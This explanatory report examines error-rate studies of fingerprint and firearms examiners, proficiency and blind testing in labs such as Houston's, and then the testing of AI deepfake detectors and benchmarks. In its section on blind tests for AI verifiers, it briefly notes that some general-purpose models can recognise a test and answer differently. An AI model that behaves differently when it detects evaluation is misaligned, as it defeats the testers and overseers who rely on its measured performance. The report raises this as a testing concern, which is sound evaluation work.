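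The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, later described the 0.1% as one wrong answer in every 1,000 declared matches. It is actually the share of comparisons between different fingers that examiners wrongly declared to be matches. In the study, where most pairs came from the same finger, about 0.2% of declared matches were wrong. The published figures imply that examiners matched roughly 61% of the usable same-finger pairs. If only one pair in 100 had come from the same finger, about one declared match in five would have been wrong at the same error rates.

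No two examiners made the same false match, and a large majority correctly excluded the finger on five of the six pairs, so an independent second examiner would probably have caught these errors. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) tested whether examiners would repeat their own mistakes. They retested 72 of the examiners on 25 of the same pairs seven months later, without telling them that they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated about 90% of their matches and exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. They repeated 30% of their false exclusions and none of the four retested false matches, but with only four cases, the true chance of repeating a false match could still be about 50%.

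*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 test of 156 examiners. The test checked whether larger databases had made errors more likely, since a search of more people finds closer look-alikes. Each examiner received 80 pairs of prints from different fingers and 20 from the same finger. Examiners wrongly matched 0.2% of the different-finger pairs and wrongly excluded 4.2% of the same-finger pairs. The 4.2% is not directly comparable with the earlier 7.5%, because the newer study also counts prints that examiners judged unusable, which lowers both rates. Among definite answers only, the rates are about 0.3% and 6.3%. Again no two examiners made the same false match, but different examiners reproduced 15% of the false exclusions.

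One participant made most of the false matches in the 2022 test, and without that person the false-match rate would have been less than half as high. A published average can therefore depend heavily on who takes part, and it is a poor guide to how reliable the examiner in a particular case is. These tests also cannot measure individual examiners well. In the 2011 study, each person compared an average of only 33 pairs of prints from different fingers, so someone who made no false matches could still have an underlying false-match rate of nearly 9%.

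*On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) accepts that fingerprint examiners can be very accurate but denies that this is enough for foundational validity. Examiners have no standard method, so the studies measured the results of an unknown mixture of methods. If a laboratory changed how its examiners worked, nobody could say whether the measured rates still applied.

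### The firearms study

Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases, the metal shells that the gun ejects. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) tested 173 examiners from 41 states on 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. All three researchers work at the FBI Laboratory, which fits poorly with PCAST's demand for testers with no stake in the outcome. However, they excluded FBI examiners and separated the staff who dealt with participants from those who prepared and scored the items.

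Each comparison involved one questioned item and two reference items from a single gun. About a third of the questioned items came from that gun, and the rest came from another gun of the same make and model. The researchers designed the test to be hard. Most of the guns had barrels and slides made one after another, which can leave similar marks, and the ammunition was steel, which takes marks less well than brass. Participants knew they were in a study. They could answer "identification", "elimination" or one of three grades of inconclusive, which the table combines. The table omits about 140 items that examiners judged unsuitable or gave no clear answer on.

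| | Same gun | Inconclusive | Different guns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets from the same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Bullets from different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |
| Cartridge cases from the same gun | 1,056 | 339 | 25 | 1,420 |
| Cartridge cases from different guns | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 2,835 |

Monson and colleagues estimated the false-match rate at 0.656% for bullets (95% interval 0.305% to 1.42%) and 0.933% for cartridge cases (0.548% to 1.57%). The false-exclusion rates were 2.87% for bullets (1.89% to 4.26%) and 1.87% for cartridge cases (1.16% to 2.99%).

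These intervals are wider than the number of comparisons would suggest because the examiners clearly differed in how often they made errors. The usual formula assumes that comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce an error, and for 20 errors in 2,842 comparisons it gives roughly 0.4% to 1.1%. About 80% of examiners made no errors with bullets, and a similar share made none with cartridge cases. The study's technical report, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), attributes 54 of the 112 errors to 13 examiners and 33 to six. One examiner declared a match on 4 of 18 pairs of bullets from different guns. Neither training nor years of experience predicted who would make errors.

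Monson and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model. It assumes that each examiner has their own error probability p, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, a and b. The number of errors an examiner makes in n comparisons then follows a binomial distribution with probability p. The published rate is the mean of the beta distribution, a / (a + b), and its interval accounts for the study having sampled 173 people as well as thousands of bullets. The rate is an average over examiners like these, most of whom would do better and a few much worse.

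### Whether an inconclusive verdict is an error

The low false-match rates depend on how the researchers count inconclusive verdicts. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs from different sources, wrongly match 10, correctly exclude 490 and leave 500 inconclusive. The next table gives the error rate under three rules for counting inconclusives, both for this example and for the pairs from different guns in the firearms study.

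| Inconclusive verdicts | Example | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as correct | 10 of 1,000 = 1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Dropped | 10 of 500 = 2% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Count as errors | 510 of 1,000 = 51% | 66% | 51% |

Monson and colleagues defend the rule in the first row, although they prefer to say that an inconclusive verdict is not an error, rather than that it is correct. A bullet may be too damaged or too faintly marked for anyone to tell which gun fired it, and an examiner who then declines to guess has done the right thing. That examiner has made no claim about the source that could be false. They also object that adding inconclusive verdicts to false matches combines a harmless answer with one that can lead to an innocent person's conviction. That is a good argument against the 51%, at least when it is presented as the chance of a false accusation.

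PCAST prefers to exclude inconclusive verdicts from error rates, because the evidence against a defendant normally comes from a definite answer. Its example is a hypothetical method that produces 990 inconclusive verdicts and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Reporting a 1% error rate for that method would be absurd, since every definite answer was wrong.

The statistician Maria Cuellar was part of a team that reviewed 28 validation studies and found flaws so serious that they made the studies invalid. She told Undark, for *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), that a student who answered "inconclusive" on her exam would not get the mark. She argues that nobody knows the true error rate, because the studies also have problems with their design, sample size and representativeness. She doesn't claim that the rate is 50%. Undark also describes a 2025 paper in which the psychologist Nicholas Scurich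 and colleagues argue that examiners can avoid risking a mistake in a test by declining to answer. In a 2022 survey, examiners reported about 20% inconclusive verdicts in their ordinary work, compared with more than 50% in some studies. This is weak evidence of evasion, because the studies may have used harder pairs. If evasion does happen, it could hide many errors. Suppose that in casework the examiners in the example gave definite answers on 300 of the 500 pairs they had left inconclusive, and wrongly matched a tenth of those 300. They would make 40 false matches instead of 10.

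Another proposal is to count an inconclusive verdict as wrong only when most experts reach a definite answer on the same pair. This would show whether the pair was undecidable or the examiner was too cautious, but experts often disagree. In one firearms study, 13 examiners were unanimous on only 7 of 20 comparisons. The majority can also be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a palm print study with 45 cases in which an examiner declared a match but the consensus was exclusion. The consensus was wrong in 36 of them.

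The likelihood ratio avoids much of this dispute because it treats "inconclusive" as a separate verdict. In the firearms study, examiners declared a match on 76.6% of the bullet pairs from the same gun and 0.70% of those from different guns, so a match has a likelihood ratio of about 109. They gave an inconclusive verdict on 20.5% of the same-gun pairs and 65.5% of the others. An inconclusive verdict was about three times as likely when the guns were different, which makes it modest evidence for the defence. Dropping inconclusive verdicts would cut the ratio for a match to 47, because it would ignore the fact that examiners reached definite answers more often when the gun was the same.

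The ratio still describes only these examiners under these conditions. About 7% of them worked in laboratories that forbid eliminations based on fine marks alone, and others said they were reluctant to eliminate a gun they could not test-fire. An inconclusive verdict could mean something else in a laboratory with different habits. The ratio also doesn't help if examiners decline to answer more often in tests than in casework.

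### Volunteers, difficult items and missing answers

The firearms researchers recruited volunteers through a professional association, conferences and email lists. Of the 256 examiners who expressed interest, 173 took part, and some of the others dropped out when they saw how much work it involved. Most participants in the 2011 fingerprint study also volunteered. If better examiners are more willing to take a test, the measured error rates will be too low. Researchers can't easily avoid this, because there is no list of all American fingerprint examiners from which to draw a random sample, and research rules require participants' consent.

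Monson and colleagues argue that the difficulty of their test works in the other direction, so their rates may be an upper bound for ordinary casework. Participants complained about the steel ammunition and about not having the gun. But a hard test need not produce more false matches when examiners can decline to answer, and in this one they left almost two-thirds of the bullets from different guns inconclusive. The difficulty may have raised the number of inconclusive verdicts more than the number of errors. "Upper bound" seems too strong, because there is no good way to tell whether the hard items outweigh the effect of relying on volunteers. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) criticises researchers for assuming that a study with the design features PCAST wanted can supply an error rate for a whole discipline.

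Participants also leave items unanswered. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) notes that some examiners in the 2022 fingerprint test did not finish. The test produced 14,224 of about 15,600 expected answers, so about 9% are missing, which is fairly low for the field. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) found that in several studies more than 20% of the examiners who signed up answered no items, and that in some studies those who did answer left more than 20% of their items blank.

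How missing answers affect the estimated error rate depends on why they are missing. If examiners stopped at random, perhaps because of a busy month at work, the remaining answers would still give a fair estimate. If they skipped the pairs they found hardest, the estimate would be too low. Statisticians call missing answers "non-ignorable" when the chance that an answer is missing depends on what it would have been, even after accounting for everything the researchers observed. Suppose examiners receive 1,000 different-source pairs, answer 630 and make 3 false matches, for a rate of about 0.5%. If they would have wrongly matched 20% of the other 370, the rate over all the pairs would be 77 in 1,000, or 7.7%. Researchers couldn't tell from the 630 answers alone which rate is closer to the truth.

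Khan and Carriquiry reanalysed a study of palm prints with a reported false-match rate of 0.4%. Before the analysis, 44% of the examiners were missing from the false-match calculation, and 37% of the items were missing for the rest. Their models let accuracy vary between examiners and let the chance of a missing answer depend on whether it would have been wrong. Under these models, the rate could be at least 8.4% if inconclusive verdicts are counted as correct, and over 28% if they are counted as missing.

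These higher figures depend on assumptions about answers that examiners never gave, so they are not better estimates of how often examiners make false matches. Khan and Carriquiry don't present their models as a solution. To choose between the assumptions, statisticians would need to know which items each examiner skipped and how hard those items were, and most studies have not released enough data for this. The reanalysis does show that a rate of 0.4% with a narrow interval can suggest far more certainty than the data support.

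### The objections to PCAST

The FBI and the Justice Department rejected much of PCAST's approach. On the day PCAST published its report, the FBI agreed that forensic science needed more research but called PCAST's criteria "subjectively derived". It complained that PCAST had not specified how many studies a method needed and had ignored published studies that seemed to meet the criteria.

PCAST then asked for the missing studies. According to PCAST (2017), an addendum to the report, 26 parties responded, citing more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. The Justice Department told PCAST in December 2016 that it had no further studies to offer. In the addendum, PCAST asked for at least two properly designed studies. Some respondents argued that experience, professional standards or research on the variety of fingerprints could establish a method's validity without a test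 of examiners' answers. PCAST replied that these were useful but could not show how often examiners were right, and that no respondent had proposed a way to find that out without testing them.

The Department of Justice returned to the subject after several courts had cited PCAST when limiting firearms testimony. Its statement disputed three of PCAST's claims. The first was that pattern comparison is part of metrology, the science of measurement. The department argued that examiners compare patterns by eye and report their conclusions in words, not quantities. It also denied that validation requires meeting all of PCAST's design criteria, and that only black-box studies can establish error rates. It added that American law allows expert testimony based on experience.

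Examiners' conclusions still need testing, though the department may be right about metrology and it is reasonable to doubt that failing one criterion makes a study worthless. A verdict in words can be wrong just as a measurement can, and if examiners don't measure anything, testing their final answers matters more because there are fewer intermediate steps to check. The point about experience concerns what a court may admit, not how often the expert is right. Experience is also a weak substitute for testing where examiners rarely learn of their mistakes, as the 65% who knew of no false exclusion illustrate.

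### Which design rules carry over to software

An AI verifier needs most of the same safeguards. Testers should use items of known origin that resemble the disputed ones, measure both kinds of error, set the threshold and the analysis beforehand, and publish the result for each item. People without a financial interest in the product should run the test, and another group should repeat it. If testers show a detector a genuine photograph beside its altered copy and ask which is fake, they create a problem similar to the closed-set one, because choosing between two versions is easier than judging one photograph alone, as a dispute usually requires. Testers should count files that the software can't open or doesn't assess as missing answers, and report these and the inconclusive verdicts in separate columns.

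PCAST hoped that automated methods would replace human judgement because researchers could then validate each step. Researchers can do this for a program with explicit rules, but much less well for a neural network, because nobody can say in advance which features of a photograph should lead to which score, even though the network's calculations are exact. For testing purposes, a trained detector is closer to a fingerprint examiner than to simple DNA analysis, so it needs black-box studies even though no person exercises judgement.

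Software needs testing even when its mathematics is explicit. In a New York murder case, two programs for analysing mixed DNA gave different results on whether a sample contained a trace (about 1%) of the defendant's DNA. When PCAST met the developers, John Buckleton agreed that such programs needed testing on different kinds of mixtures. Mark Perlin argued that his program didn't, because its likelihood-ratio method could not mathematically implicate the wrong person. PCAST disagreed, since the calculation also relies on assumptions about DNA profiles that may be false. It accepted such programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest had contributed at least 20% of the DNA. An AI verifier's error rates should likewise be limited to the conditions tested, such as file types, compression levels and generators.

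The rule about using many examiners does not apply to AI detectors. If 173 laboratories run the same version of a detector with the same settings, they count as one examiner, so testers should add more varied items instead. A detector's speed also removes a weakness of the human studies. An examiner can spend weeks on 100 comparisons, while a detector can process thousands of photographs in an afternoon, so testers can measure the error rate of the same system that will judge the evidence. That rate applies only to the version tested, because an update can change it.

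A second fingerprint examiner would have caught every false match in the two large studies, but running a trained detector again normally gives the same score and repeats the same mistake. A different detector may help, but only to the extent that it makes different errors. A general-purpose model can change its answer between runs, as Gemini did with the White House picture, so testers should run each item several times to check whether the answers are consistent, though consistent answers could still all be wrong.

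Tests of AI detectors can have a bias similar to that of studies with volunteer examiners, because a detector's developer can choose which version to submit and whether to publish the result. Representative items are also harder to find than in the firearms study, because a forger can try one generator after another until the detector accepts a fake. The missed-fake rate that researchers measure on fakes made without such attempts may therefore be far lower than the rate on fakes that reach a dispute.

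## Proficiency tests and blind tests in working laboratories

The average error rate from a black-box study does not show how often the particular examiner testifying in court makes errors. In the firearms study, 13 of the 173 examiners made nearly half of the errors. Errors also depend on the laboratory, which decides who checks the work, how staff store the evidence and which chemicals they buy. A study that sends prepared items to volunteers tests very little of this.

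A proficiency test is a recurring test of a working examiner, laboratory or system on items of known origin, which builds a record for each one tested. Saks (2018), in *The Disregarded Necessity*, argues that no test of a method that depends on judgement can be "once-and-done". Examiners may change how they work over the years, for better or worse, and outsiders can detect this only by testing them again.

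### Commercial proficiency tests

Accredited American crime laboratories must take outside proficiency tests, and a leading supplier is Collaborative Testing Services (CTS). In *The Proficiency of Experts* (2018), the law professors Garrett and Mitchell collected the results of 39 CTS fingerprint tests from 1995 to 2016.

CTS makes the tests and mails them to laboratories. A participant typically receives about a dozen latent prints, along with reference prints from several known people, and decides which of those people, if any, left each latent print. Participants know they are being tested, and they have no time limit or outside supervisor. They may therefore consult colleagues, and nobody outside the laboratory knows whether an answer came from one examiner or several. The latent prints are usually clearer than those from crime scenes, and participants can rule out many of the reference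 prints from the overall pattern alone. One participant in 1999 commented that the test was "Quite easy!" The president of CTS told a national commission that he had been under commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

Even so, some participants made errors in nearly every test. The table gives a selection.

| Year | Participants | Made at least one false match | Missed at least one true match |
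|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 156 | 22% | 43% |
| 2003 | 336 | 1% | 8% |
| 2006 | 333 | 23% | 3% |
| 2009 | 419 | 1% | 2% |
| 2014 | 587 | 11% | 9% |
| 2016 | 431 | 10% | 3% |

Garrett and Mitchell report an average of 7% for each kind of error and call the false-match figures "surprisingly high". But these figures are the percentage of participants who made at least one error, whereas the black-box studies report the percentage of comparisons that were wrong. If every participant judged 12 prints and errors were evenly spread, a false-match rate of 0.6% per print would result in 7% of participants making at least one false match. That rate is still higher than the 0.1% to 0.2% in the FBI-sponsored fingerprint studies, but much closer than 7%.

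CTS warns against using its reports to determine a discipline's error rate, because a study of error rates would have a very different design. Its choices about what to count also affect the results. In 2010 it dropped one print from the scoring because 29% of participants had failed to identify it. In 2013 it left out 199 inexperienced participants who had taken the test under supervision in a classroom and apparently made far more errors than the others. Both decisions may have been reasonable for a company comparing laboratories, but they would be serious faults in a study of error rates.

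Even a unanimous answer can be wrong, as it was in a proficiency test in handwriting identification that Saks recalls.

### How Houston disguises its tests

People who know they are taking a test may work differently. Quigley-McBride and Blackall cite research suggesting that forensic examiners are less willing to declare a match when they know they are being tested. In a 1977 national study, laboratories made more false positive and false negative errors on samples disguised as routine work than on declared test samples.

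The Houston Forensic Science Center, a laboratory that works mostly for the city's police but is independent of them, began blind tests in September 2015. It started with toxicology and added firearms, seized drugs, DNA, fingerprints and digital evidence over the next three years. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how a mock case enters the ordinary work:

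1. The quality division, which is separate from the sections that analyse evidence, invents a case. It takes a suspect's name from an online name generator, picks a street address in Houston and creates a case number in the police records system.
2. Its staff prepare the evidence and record the expected answer. For a drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the seller's label and pack the tubes in a standard police kit. For a fingerprint case, they use prints from colleagues whose reference prints are in the local database under false names.
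3. They enter the case in the police evidence system and take the item to the police property room, where it receives a barcode like any other.
4. They request the analysis in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. They also tell the officer about the case, in case the analyst calls with a question.
5. An analyst receives the case, in most sections at random, and reports on it. The quality division then compares the report with the expected answer.

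By 2018 the laboratory aimed to submit mock cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly casework.

Mock evidence must also stay out of real investigations. The mock fingerprint cases are all burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes, because the laboratory searches only the local database for these crimes. DNA analysts compare each unknown profile with an internal list that includes the mock samples, to keep mock profiles out of the national DNA database. This safeguard failed at least once. According to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2025), two mock profiles reached the national database by accident, but the laboratory removed them when it noticed and no investigation was harmed.

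### What the Houston tests found

By the end of 2018, the quality division had submitted 973 mock cases and the laboratory had completed 901. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew they were taking part in a blind second check. The table shows the other 861.

| Discipline | Completed | Recognised as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 |
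| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 |
| Phones and other digital devices | 10 | 0 |
| Audio and video | 4 | 0 |

Analysts recognised 51 of the 861 as tests, or about 6%. The clues included forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold one. Two analysts who sat near each other received the same drug sample and noticed that their readings were almost identical. One firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and guessed correctly that it was a test, although she had never handled that gun.

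Hundl and colleagues rate all 901 completed cases as satisfactory. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.3%, but that figure would mean little because three-quarters of the cases were blood and drug analyses. The standard for "satisfactory" was also lenient in places. A fingerprint case still passed when the search missed the right person, as long as that person wasn't on the database's list of candidates. Only six fingerprint cases went on to full confirmation, and the examiners got all six right.

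The mock cases exposed some mistakes in procedure. An analyst captured only part of the text messages on a phone. In a drug case, a supervisor and an analyst missed a ticked box for fingerprint work on the packaging. The expected answers were sometimes wrong too. One analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample meant to contain only cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated it during preparation.

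The firearms results are the easiest to compare with a black-box study. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 mock cases from December 2015 to June 2021. Examiners made no false matches in 143 comparisons of items from different guns, and no false exclusions in 386 comparisons of items from the same gun. But they left 74% of the different-gun comparisons and 31% of the same-gun comparisons inconclusive. The laboratory had deliberately included hard items, so these rates may not match those in casework.

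Houston's examiners made no false matches in 143 comparisons, which gives an upper bound of about 2% on their false-match rate. The true bound is higher because many comparisons came from the same case. This result is compatible with the false-match rates of 0.7% and 0.9% in the black-box study, so it can't show that Houston's examiners are any better. It also applies to pairs of examiners, since a second examiner had checked every conclusion. Nobody could establish the right answer for another 12 comparisons, because staff had not marked the bullets with invisible ink or the marks had rubbed off.

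In 2024, mock cases helped uncover a fault that did not involve human judgement. Houston was sending some of its DNA work to an outside laboratory, Signature Science. Texas Public Radio's *Faulty tests spur questions about DNA findings in criminal cases in Texas* (2025) reports that the number of samples with puzzling results rose from about two to 45 that summer, or 14% of the samples. Many yielded little or no DNA. The cause appears to have been a faulty chemical in cartridges made by Qiagen, whose kits laboratories use worldwide. Qiagen said the kits had passed its own checks and that it had received fewer than 10 complaints nationwide. The Texas public safety department began reviewing 700 cases.

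An analyst who finds no DNA on a real swab from a crime scene can't be sure that there was any to find, whereas the laboratory knows whether a mock sample contains DNA.

### Costs and practical obstacles

In 2018, materials for the mock cases cost about $30,000, compared with about $28,000 for the laboratory's commercial proficiency tests. Nearly all of the $30,000 was spent on blood samples. Materials for the other sections cost almost nothing, partly because the police gave the laboratory drugs, phones and guns that they were about to destroy. These figures exclude labour. Hundl and colleagues think such a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

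Making convincing evidence was harder than paying for it. Quality division staff learned to write messily or with the wrong hand. Analysts who correctly identify a mock case receive a Starbucks gift card, and those who wrongly call a real case a test pay $1. The reward helps the laboratory find flaws in its mock cases, but it also encourages analysts to look for tests. The programme also depends on the police, who have to give the laboratory access to their records system and let it use officers' names, so a laboratory on worse terms with its police force could not easily copy it.

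The programme has also shrunk. The 2018 targets add up to 71 mock cases and blind second checks a month, while the goals in the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) add up to 28, with no separate goal for fingerprint comparison.

### The Mayfield case and independent checks

After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A search of the FBI's database produced 20 candidates, and an examiner matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner and a unit chief, who both knew the first examiner's conclusion, confirmed the match. In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested Mayfield in May. An outside expert working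 for the court, who also knew the FBI's conclusion, agreed with it. By then the Spanish police had matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, and the FBI apologised.

Four experts made the same false match in the Mayfield case. In the two large FBI-sponsored studies, where examiners worked separately, no two made the same false match. This suggests that the first expert in the Mayfield case influenced the later ones. But the Justice Department's inspector general found that the two men's prints were unusually similar, so examiners working separately might also have made the mistake. The inspector general also found that the FBI examiners had let Mayfield's reference print influence what they saw in the blurred one.

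The Houston laboratory has tried hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the second. In eight of the 40 blind checks in firearms cases, the two examiners disagreed at first, then discussed the evidence until they agreed. Hundl and colleagues don't say who had been right. Some of those disagreements might never have come up if the second examiner had seen the first conclusion. Quigley-McBride and Blackall point out that current American standards for fingerprint work accept either blind or non-blind checks.

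### Whether courts should demand proof of proficiency

American judges usually accept expert witnesses based on their training and experience. Garrett and Mitchell argue that these are poor guides to performance, and that courts should ask for test results instead. They think this matters most for examiners who rely on judgement, because nobody else can retrace their steps to find any mistake. At a minimum, a witness should have to show that they do better than chance and better than an untrained person. Even when a witness passes, the other side should be able to obtain the test results and present them to the jury.

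One objection is that the existing tests are too easy to prove much. Garrett and Mitchell agree, and want realistic blind tests supervised by a regulator. Another objection is that laboratories will stop taking voluntary tests if lawyers can use the results against them. Garrett and Mitchell reply that making the tests compulsory would solve this problem. Some critics say that many of the errors in CTS tests are probably clerical, such as writing an answer on the wrong line. This matters when judging an examiner's ability to notice detail, but a clerical error in a real case can also send the wrong person to prison.

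A bigger difficulty is that each examiner judges too few pairs, as in the black-box studies. An examiner who judges 20 pairs of prints from different people in each year's tests would need about 15 years without a false match to bring the upper 95% confidence bound on their false-match rate below 1%, and their skill could change in that time. Individual testing can therefore identify a very poor examiner, but it can't show that someone is as good as the best in the black-box studies. A court would need both the average for the discipline and the witness's own record, and it should not treat a clean record as proof of a very low error rate.

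### The equivalent for an AI verifier

Forensic laboratories have tried retesting, fresh test items and disguised tests on people and equipment. The case for using these methods on AI verifiers is inferred from that experience.

Laboratories should retest a verifier after every update to its model, because the updated model is in effect a new examiner. An unaltered detector does not drift as a person might, but an update can suddenly change its answers, including ones it used to get right. A new threshold, a reworded prompt or different image-resizing software can have the same effect, so laboratories should retest after these changes too.

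Houston did something similar when it lost confidence in DNA results from Signature Science, an outside laboratory. It stopped sending samples and resumed only after the laboratory had tested 340 samples across its instruments and reanalysed 87 mock cases. Houston also ran mock cases through a machine that turns a swab into a DNA profile in one to two hours, before seeking accreditation to use it. An organisation could likewise suspend its AI verifier after each update until the new version has passed testing. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the organisation needs the provider to promise not to change it without notice.

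Hidden test items have to be new to the examiner or system being tested. Houston tries not to give a fingerprint examiner several cases under the same false name. Reusing items is riskier with AI, because a model trained on the test photographs may learn the answers without getting any better at judging other photographs. Submitting a test item to a company's online service also gives the company a copy. Testers can still use old items to see which verdicts an update has changed, but they should measure error rates on items that no version has been trained or tested on.

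Test items should also arrive through the ordinary queue. This matters most for general-purpose models, some of which can recognise a test and may answer differently. A simple trained detector can't tell that it is being tested, but the people who run it may take more care with a file they believe to be a test. Using the queue also tests everything around the model, such as the website that compresses each upload and the employee who copies the verdict into a report. The items must look like ordinary submissions. A batch of photographs from one camera with consecutive timestamps would be easy to spot, as the neat handwriting was in Houston. Someone must also be ready to withdraw each mock item before it affects a real person's claim.

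A blind test of this kind will usually be too small to establish a low error rate. If an insurer checks 10,000 photographs a year and adds 5% mock items, half of them genuine, it gets 250 genuine test items. Even if the verifier calls none of them fake, the upper bound on its rate of false "fake" calls is 1.2%, far above the 0.09% that some uses require. The insurer would therefore need a large declared test of each version to estimate the error rate, and could use the blind test to check whether the verifier does much worse in daily use. If the declared test gave a rate of 0.1% and the verifier then called five of the 250 genuine blind items fake, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The insurer should then look for differences between the two sets of photographs, or for something that alters the files before they reach the model.

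## Benchmark tests of automated deepfake detectors

Few insurers or courts could run a large declared test of a detector themselves. Researchers run such tests on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of genuine and fake items used to compare many detectors. Most published figures for detector accuracy come from benchmarks. How far a figure applies to a disputed item depends on how the researchers built the collection and what they counted.

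### How researchers build a benchmark

A benchmark needs items of known origin. Researchers can make the fakes themselves, so they know which generator produced each one, or they can collect suspicious items people have already shared. Shared items are closer to those in real disputes, but someone has to establish whether each one is genuine, usually by finding the original or a fact-check.

The researchers divide the items into a training set, from which detectors learn, and a test set, which they hold back. If copies of the same video are in both sets, a detector can do well just by recognising the footage. Some newer benchmarks have only a test set, and developers train their detectors on other data. Each detector then scores every test item. Some researchers apply a threshold to the scores and count both kinds of error, but many report only the AUC.

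The labels depend on what the researchers mean by "fake". Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, count a real photograph with a misleading story as real, and they leave out ordinary Photoshop work such as a swapped sign. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, count Photoshop work as fake and label mixed items, such as real war footage with a false location, by what the whole post is meant to convey. Both teams dropped items whose labels they could not settle, which is unavoidable but removes some of the cases people are most likely to dispute.

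### What can make a score misleading

A detector usually does best on fakes from generators it has trained on. *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* (Guan, Zhang and Horan, 2024) reports that researchers at NIST, the US government's measurement institute, trained two image detectors on fakes from older generators and then tested them on fakes from newer ones. One detector performed well and the other did not. *FakeI2V-Bench* (Li, Ran and Chen, 2026) tested 20 detectors on 97,548 videos from four datasets. The detector DeMamba had an AUC of 0.94 on a dataset its own developers built, but only 0.54 and 0.52 on two sets of face-swap videos, so the first score alone would give a badly inflated estimate of its performance.

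Many benchmarks also have roughly equal numbers of genuine and fake items, which distorts precision (the share of "fake" verdicts that are right) but not the two error rates. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the most accurate commercial image detector caught 79% of the fakes with a precision of 97%. If it processed all 1,208 fake and 767 genuine images in the collection, it caught about 954 of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 30 (4%) of the genuine images. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 17% if only 1% of the images were fake.

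Researchers can also make a detector look more accurate than it is by choosing its threshold after seeing the test labels. The equal error rate, a common measure, is calculated this way. It is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of authentic items it calls fake, and finding that threshold requires the labels.

A benchmark can overstate a detector's accuracy if its genuine and fake images are compressed differently. If all the genuine photographs are JPEG files and all the fakes are PNG files, a detector can get a perfect score by learning to tell the formats apart. Even without such a shortcut, format affects accuracy. On the leaderboard of DFBench's *The Image Deepfake Detection Benchmark 2025*, the top detector, from Resemble.ai, correctly classified 90.4% of PNG files but only 81.2% of JPEGs. The leaderboard also shows that this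 detector missed about 25% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 5% of the genuine images.

The genuine images in a benchmark can also be cleaner than those a detector has to judge in practice. Lin and colleagues compared genuine political images from social media with the genuine images in laboratory datasets, which include sharp, high-resolution portraits and celebrity photographs from a 2015 collection. The two groups had clearly different patterns of fine detail, and most of the political images had low resolution after platforms had shrunk and recompressed them. A detector that rarely mistakes a studio portrait for a fake may make that error much more often with a blurry picture from a rally, and a benchmark full of portraits would not reveal this.

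### The fall on material from 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* exposed several of these problems. Its items came from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service where journalists and later the public could submit suspicious media, and from posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items by tracing originals, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of generation. When the team's leader rechecked a tenth of the items, the new labels differed from the old ones on 7% to 9% of them, mostly over whether an item was clear enough to label.

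Chandra and colleagues tested nine open detectors that had done very well on the datasets in their original papers. The AUC of the video detector GenConViT fell from 0.96 to 0.63, and that of the audio detector AASIST fell from 1.00 to 0.43. They report average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores listed for the three video detectors imply a fall of about 41%. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that loses half of a near-perfect score does about as well as guessing.

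The error rates were just as poor. GenConViT missed 50% of the fake videos and wrongly flagged 31% of the genuine ones. UnivFD, the image detector whose error rate on smartphone photographs ranged from 0.2% to 39.1%, labeled 99% of genuine images fake in this test. It missed almost no fakes only because it labeled nearly everything fake.

Commercial detectors did better, though none reached 90% accuracy. The best audio result, 89%, is probably too high because commercial detectors helped determine some of the labels. When the labellers could not trace a recording, they marked it as fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. The vendors' contracts required anonymity, so a buyer can't tell which product received which score.

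Retraining on 60% of the collection raised AUC on the remaining 40% to 0.91 for AASIST and 0.82 for GenConViT. This suggests that old training data caused much of the fall. But the training and test items came from the same collection, so the higher scores may not last once new generators appear. According to a summary in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), newer tests have found a similar gap between scores in the laboratory and scores on real-world material.

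### Real political fakes

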